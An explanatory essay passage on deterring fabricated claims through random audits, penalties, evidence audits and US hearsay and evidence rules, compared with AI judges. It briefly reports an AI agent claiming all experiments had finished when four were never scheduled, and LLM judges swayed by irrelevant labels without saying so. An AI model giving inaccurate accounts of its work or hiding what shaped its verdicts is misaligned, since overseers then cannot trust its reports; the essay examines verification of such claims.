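One way is to accept most claims unchecked and audit a few at random. Suppose a fabricator gains g if nobody checks the claim, and loses F if an audit exposes it. If the verifier audits a share q of claims, fabrication earns on average

(1 − q) × g − q × F

This is zero or less, so that fabrication does not pay, when

q ≥ g / (g + F)

If a false claim brings $1,000 and exposure costs $9,000, the verifier has to audit one claim in ten to remove the expected profit from fabrication. At that rate, the fabricator's average gain of $900 equals the average loss of $900. If the verifier audited only 5% of claims, each fabrication would earn an average of $500.

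| Penalty, compared with the gain | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Audits would reduce the work for the venue in the earlier example, which could check only half of its 1,000 monthly claims. Auditing one in ten would take 200 of its 1,000 reviewer hours. Most claimants would never have to hand over their records, but they would have to keep them in case the verifier asked. This is easier on a hospital or a small laboratory than a demand for public data.

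Audits fail when there is nothing to examine. Let d be the chance that an audit of a fabricated claim exposes it. The required rate becomes

q ≥ g / (d × (g + F))

With a penalty nine times the gain, audits that catch fabrication half the time have to cover 20% of claims to deter it. If they catch it less than 10% of the time, even auditing every claim will not deter it. If claimants can escape the penalty by saying that the log was lost, the detection rate d falls close to zero. The verifier therefore has to announce beforehand that claimants must keep their records, and penalize those who cannot produce them. Some honest people will lose their files and be penalized, so this penalty should be smaller than the one for proven fabrication.

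Penalties can also be too weak. Authors who failed to satisfy Miyakawa's requests for raw data lost a publication in one journal, and other journals later published 14 of the 40 papers. A company that is about to close, or a person who submits under a false name, may have almost nothing to lose. An AI agent does not pay fines or need a career, so the penalty has to fall on the person or company that submits its work. arXiv's one-year ban does this, and it matters most to authors who depend on arXiv.

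Deterrence also works only if the claimant knows the claim is false. Claude Fable 5 reported that all its planned experiments had finished when it had not scheduled four of them, because it relied on its own faulty count. A penalty can't deter a mistake the agent hasn't noticed, although it might persuade the agent's operator to check the work. A low audit rate also gives little protection against a single disastrous claim. If a false report could lead a hospital to install dangerous software, the verifier should check every report of that kind, however rarely it audits the rest.

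A verifier can audit evidence and admit it only if it meets set conditions. Wang and colleagues tested AI agents on reproducing published results, and required each agent to submit new measurements with evidence of how it had obtained them. A separate AI auditor traced each number to an output file, a record of the run and the script that produced it. It also checked timestamps and file hashes where these existed. A result counted as a success only if it was close enough to the published one and the auditor had not invalidated it. A missing result counted as a failure to reproduce, with no presumption of fraud.

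### How courts handle the problem

Courts have long had to decide cases on evidence that one side cannot test, and they set thresholds for belief. In most US civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not, which matches the formula's threshold of 0.5 when both kinds of error are equally bad. Criminal courts require much stronger proof. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

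U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) generally excludes hearsay from US federal courts (Rule 802). Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. If a witness testifies that a technician told her the method fixed 31 bugs, and a party offers this as proof that the method fixed them, the technician's statement is hearsay. The other side cannot question the technician because he is not in court. The court excludes his statement without concluding that he lied, so exclusion is closest to giving the evidence no weight.

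The same words may be admissible for another purpose. If a company denies that anyone warned it about a device, a party can offer the engineer's message to prove that the company received a warning, whether or not what the message said was true.

The exceptions to the hearsay rule resemble admission on conditions. Under Rule 803(6), a court may admit a business record if it was made at about the time of the events by someone with knowledge of them, or from information such a person supplied. The business must have kept the record as part of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must confirm this by testimony or certificate. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation was untrustworthy. A laboratory's routine log fits these conditions much better than a report written to persuade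 a verifier.

Rule 804 allows some statements by people who cannot testify, including statements against their own interests. A researcher who admits that her trials failed, and loses a grant as a result, is more believable than one who announces a success. Rule 807 adds a general exception for hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, if it is also better evidence on the point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain.

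Rule 1002 requires the original of a document, recording or photograph when a party wants to prove what it contains. Courts usually accept a copy. Under Rule 1004, they also accept other evidence if no court process can obtain the original, or if it was lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed it in bad faith. Rule 1006, which is close to the agent's case, lets a party summarize records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, but the party must let the other parties examine the originals or copies. By that standard, the agent could report "31 of 40" without printing the log, as long as it let the other side see it.

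A court can also infer that missing evidence would have hurt the party who lost it. For electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this inference. The party must have had a duty to preserve the record for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost something that nobody can restore or replace. Even then, the court may presume that the record was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Carelessness can lead to milder measures if the loss harmed the other side. A federal judge therefore needs much more than a missing record to draw the conclusion that He and colleagues' judges had to draw automatically.

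### Where the comparison with AI judges breaks down

The hearsay rule was written for people. *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, the University of Iowa's online copy of the text, defines a statement as "a person's" assertion, which, read literally, leaves out a number that an AI agent generated by itself. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has ordered an amendment to Rule 801 that takes effect on 1 December 2026. The test of intent in Rule 37(e) is just as awkward to apply to an AI agent. An agent may fail to save a log without anyone having decided to hide it, and a court would have to ask what its operator intended.

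Courts also have powers that an AI judge lacks. They can order a company to produce its log and punish it if it refuses. Witnesses testify under oath and can go to prison for lying. The other side has a lawyer with a strong motive to find weak points in the evidence, while an AI judge often hears only from the claimant. The AI judge could question the agent, but an agent that relied on a faulty count would probably repeat its mistake.

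In a jury trial, the judge can rule on disputed evidence before the jurors hear it, but a language model acting as a judge reads the evidence and the instruction to disregard it in the same prompt. Irrelevant labels and random earlier scores changed the verdicts of such models, which often didn't mention them in their reasons. A developer who wants an AI judge to give uncheckable evidence no weight should therefore have a separate program remove it before the model reads the case.
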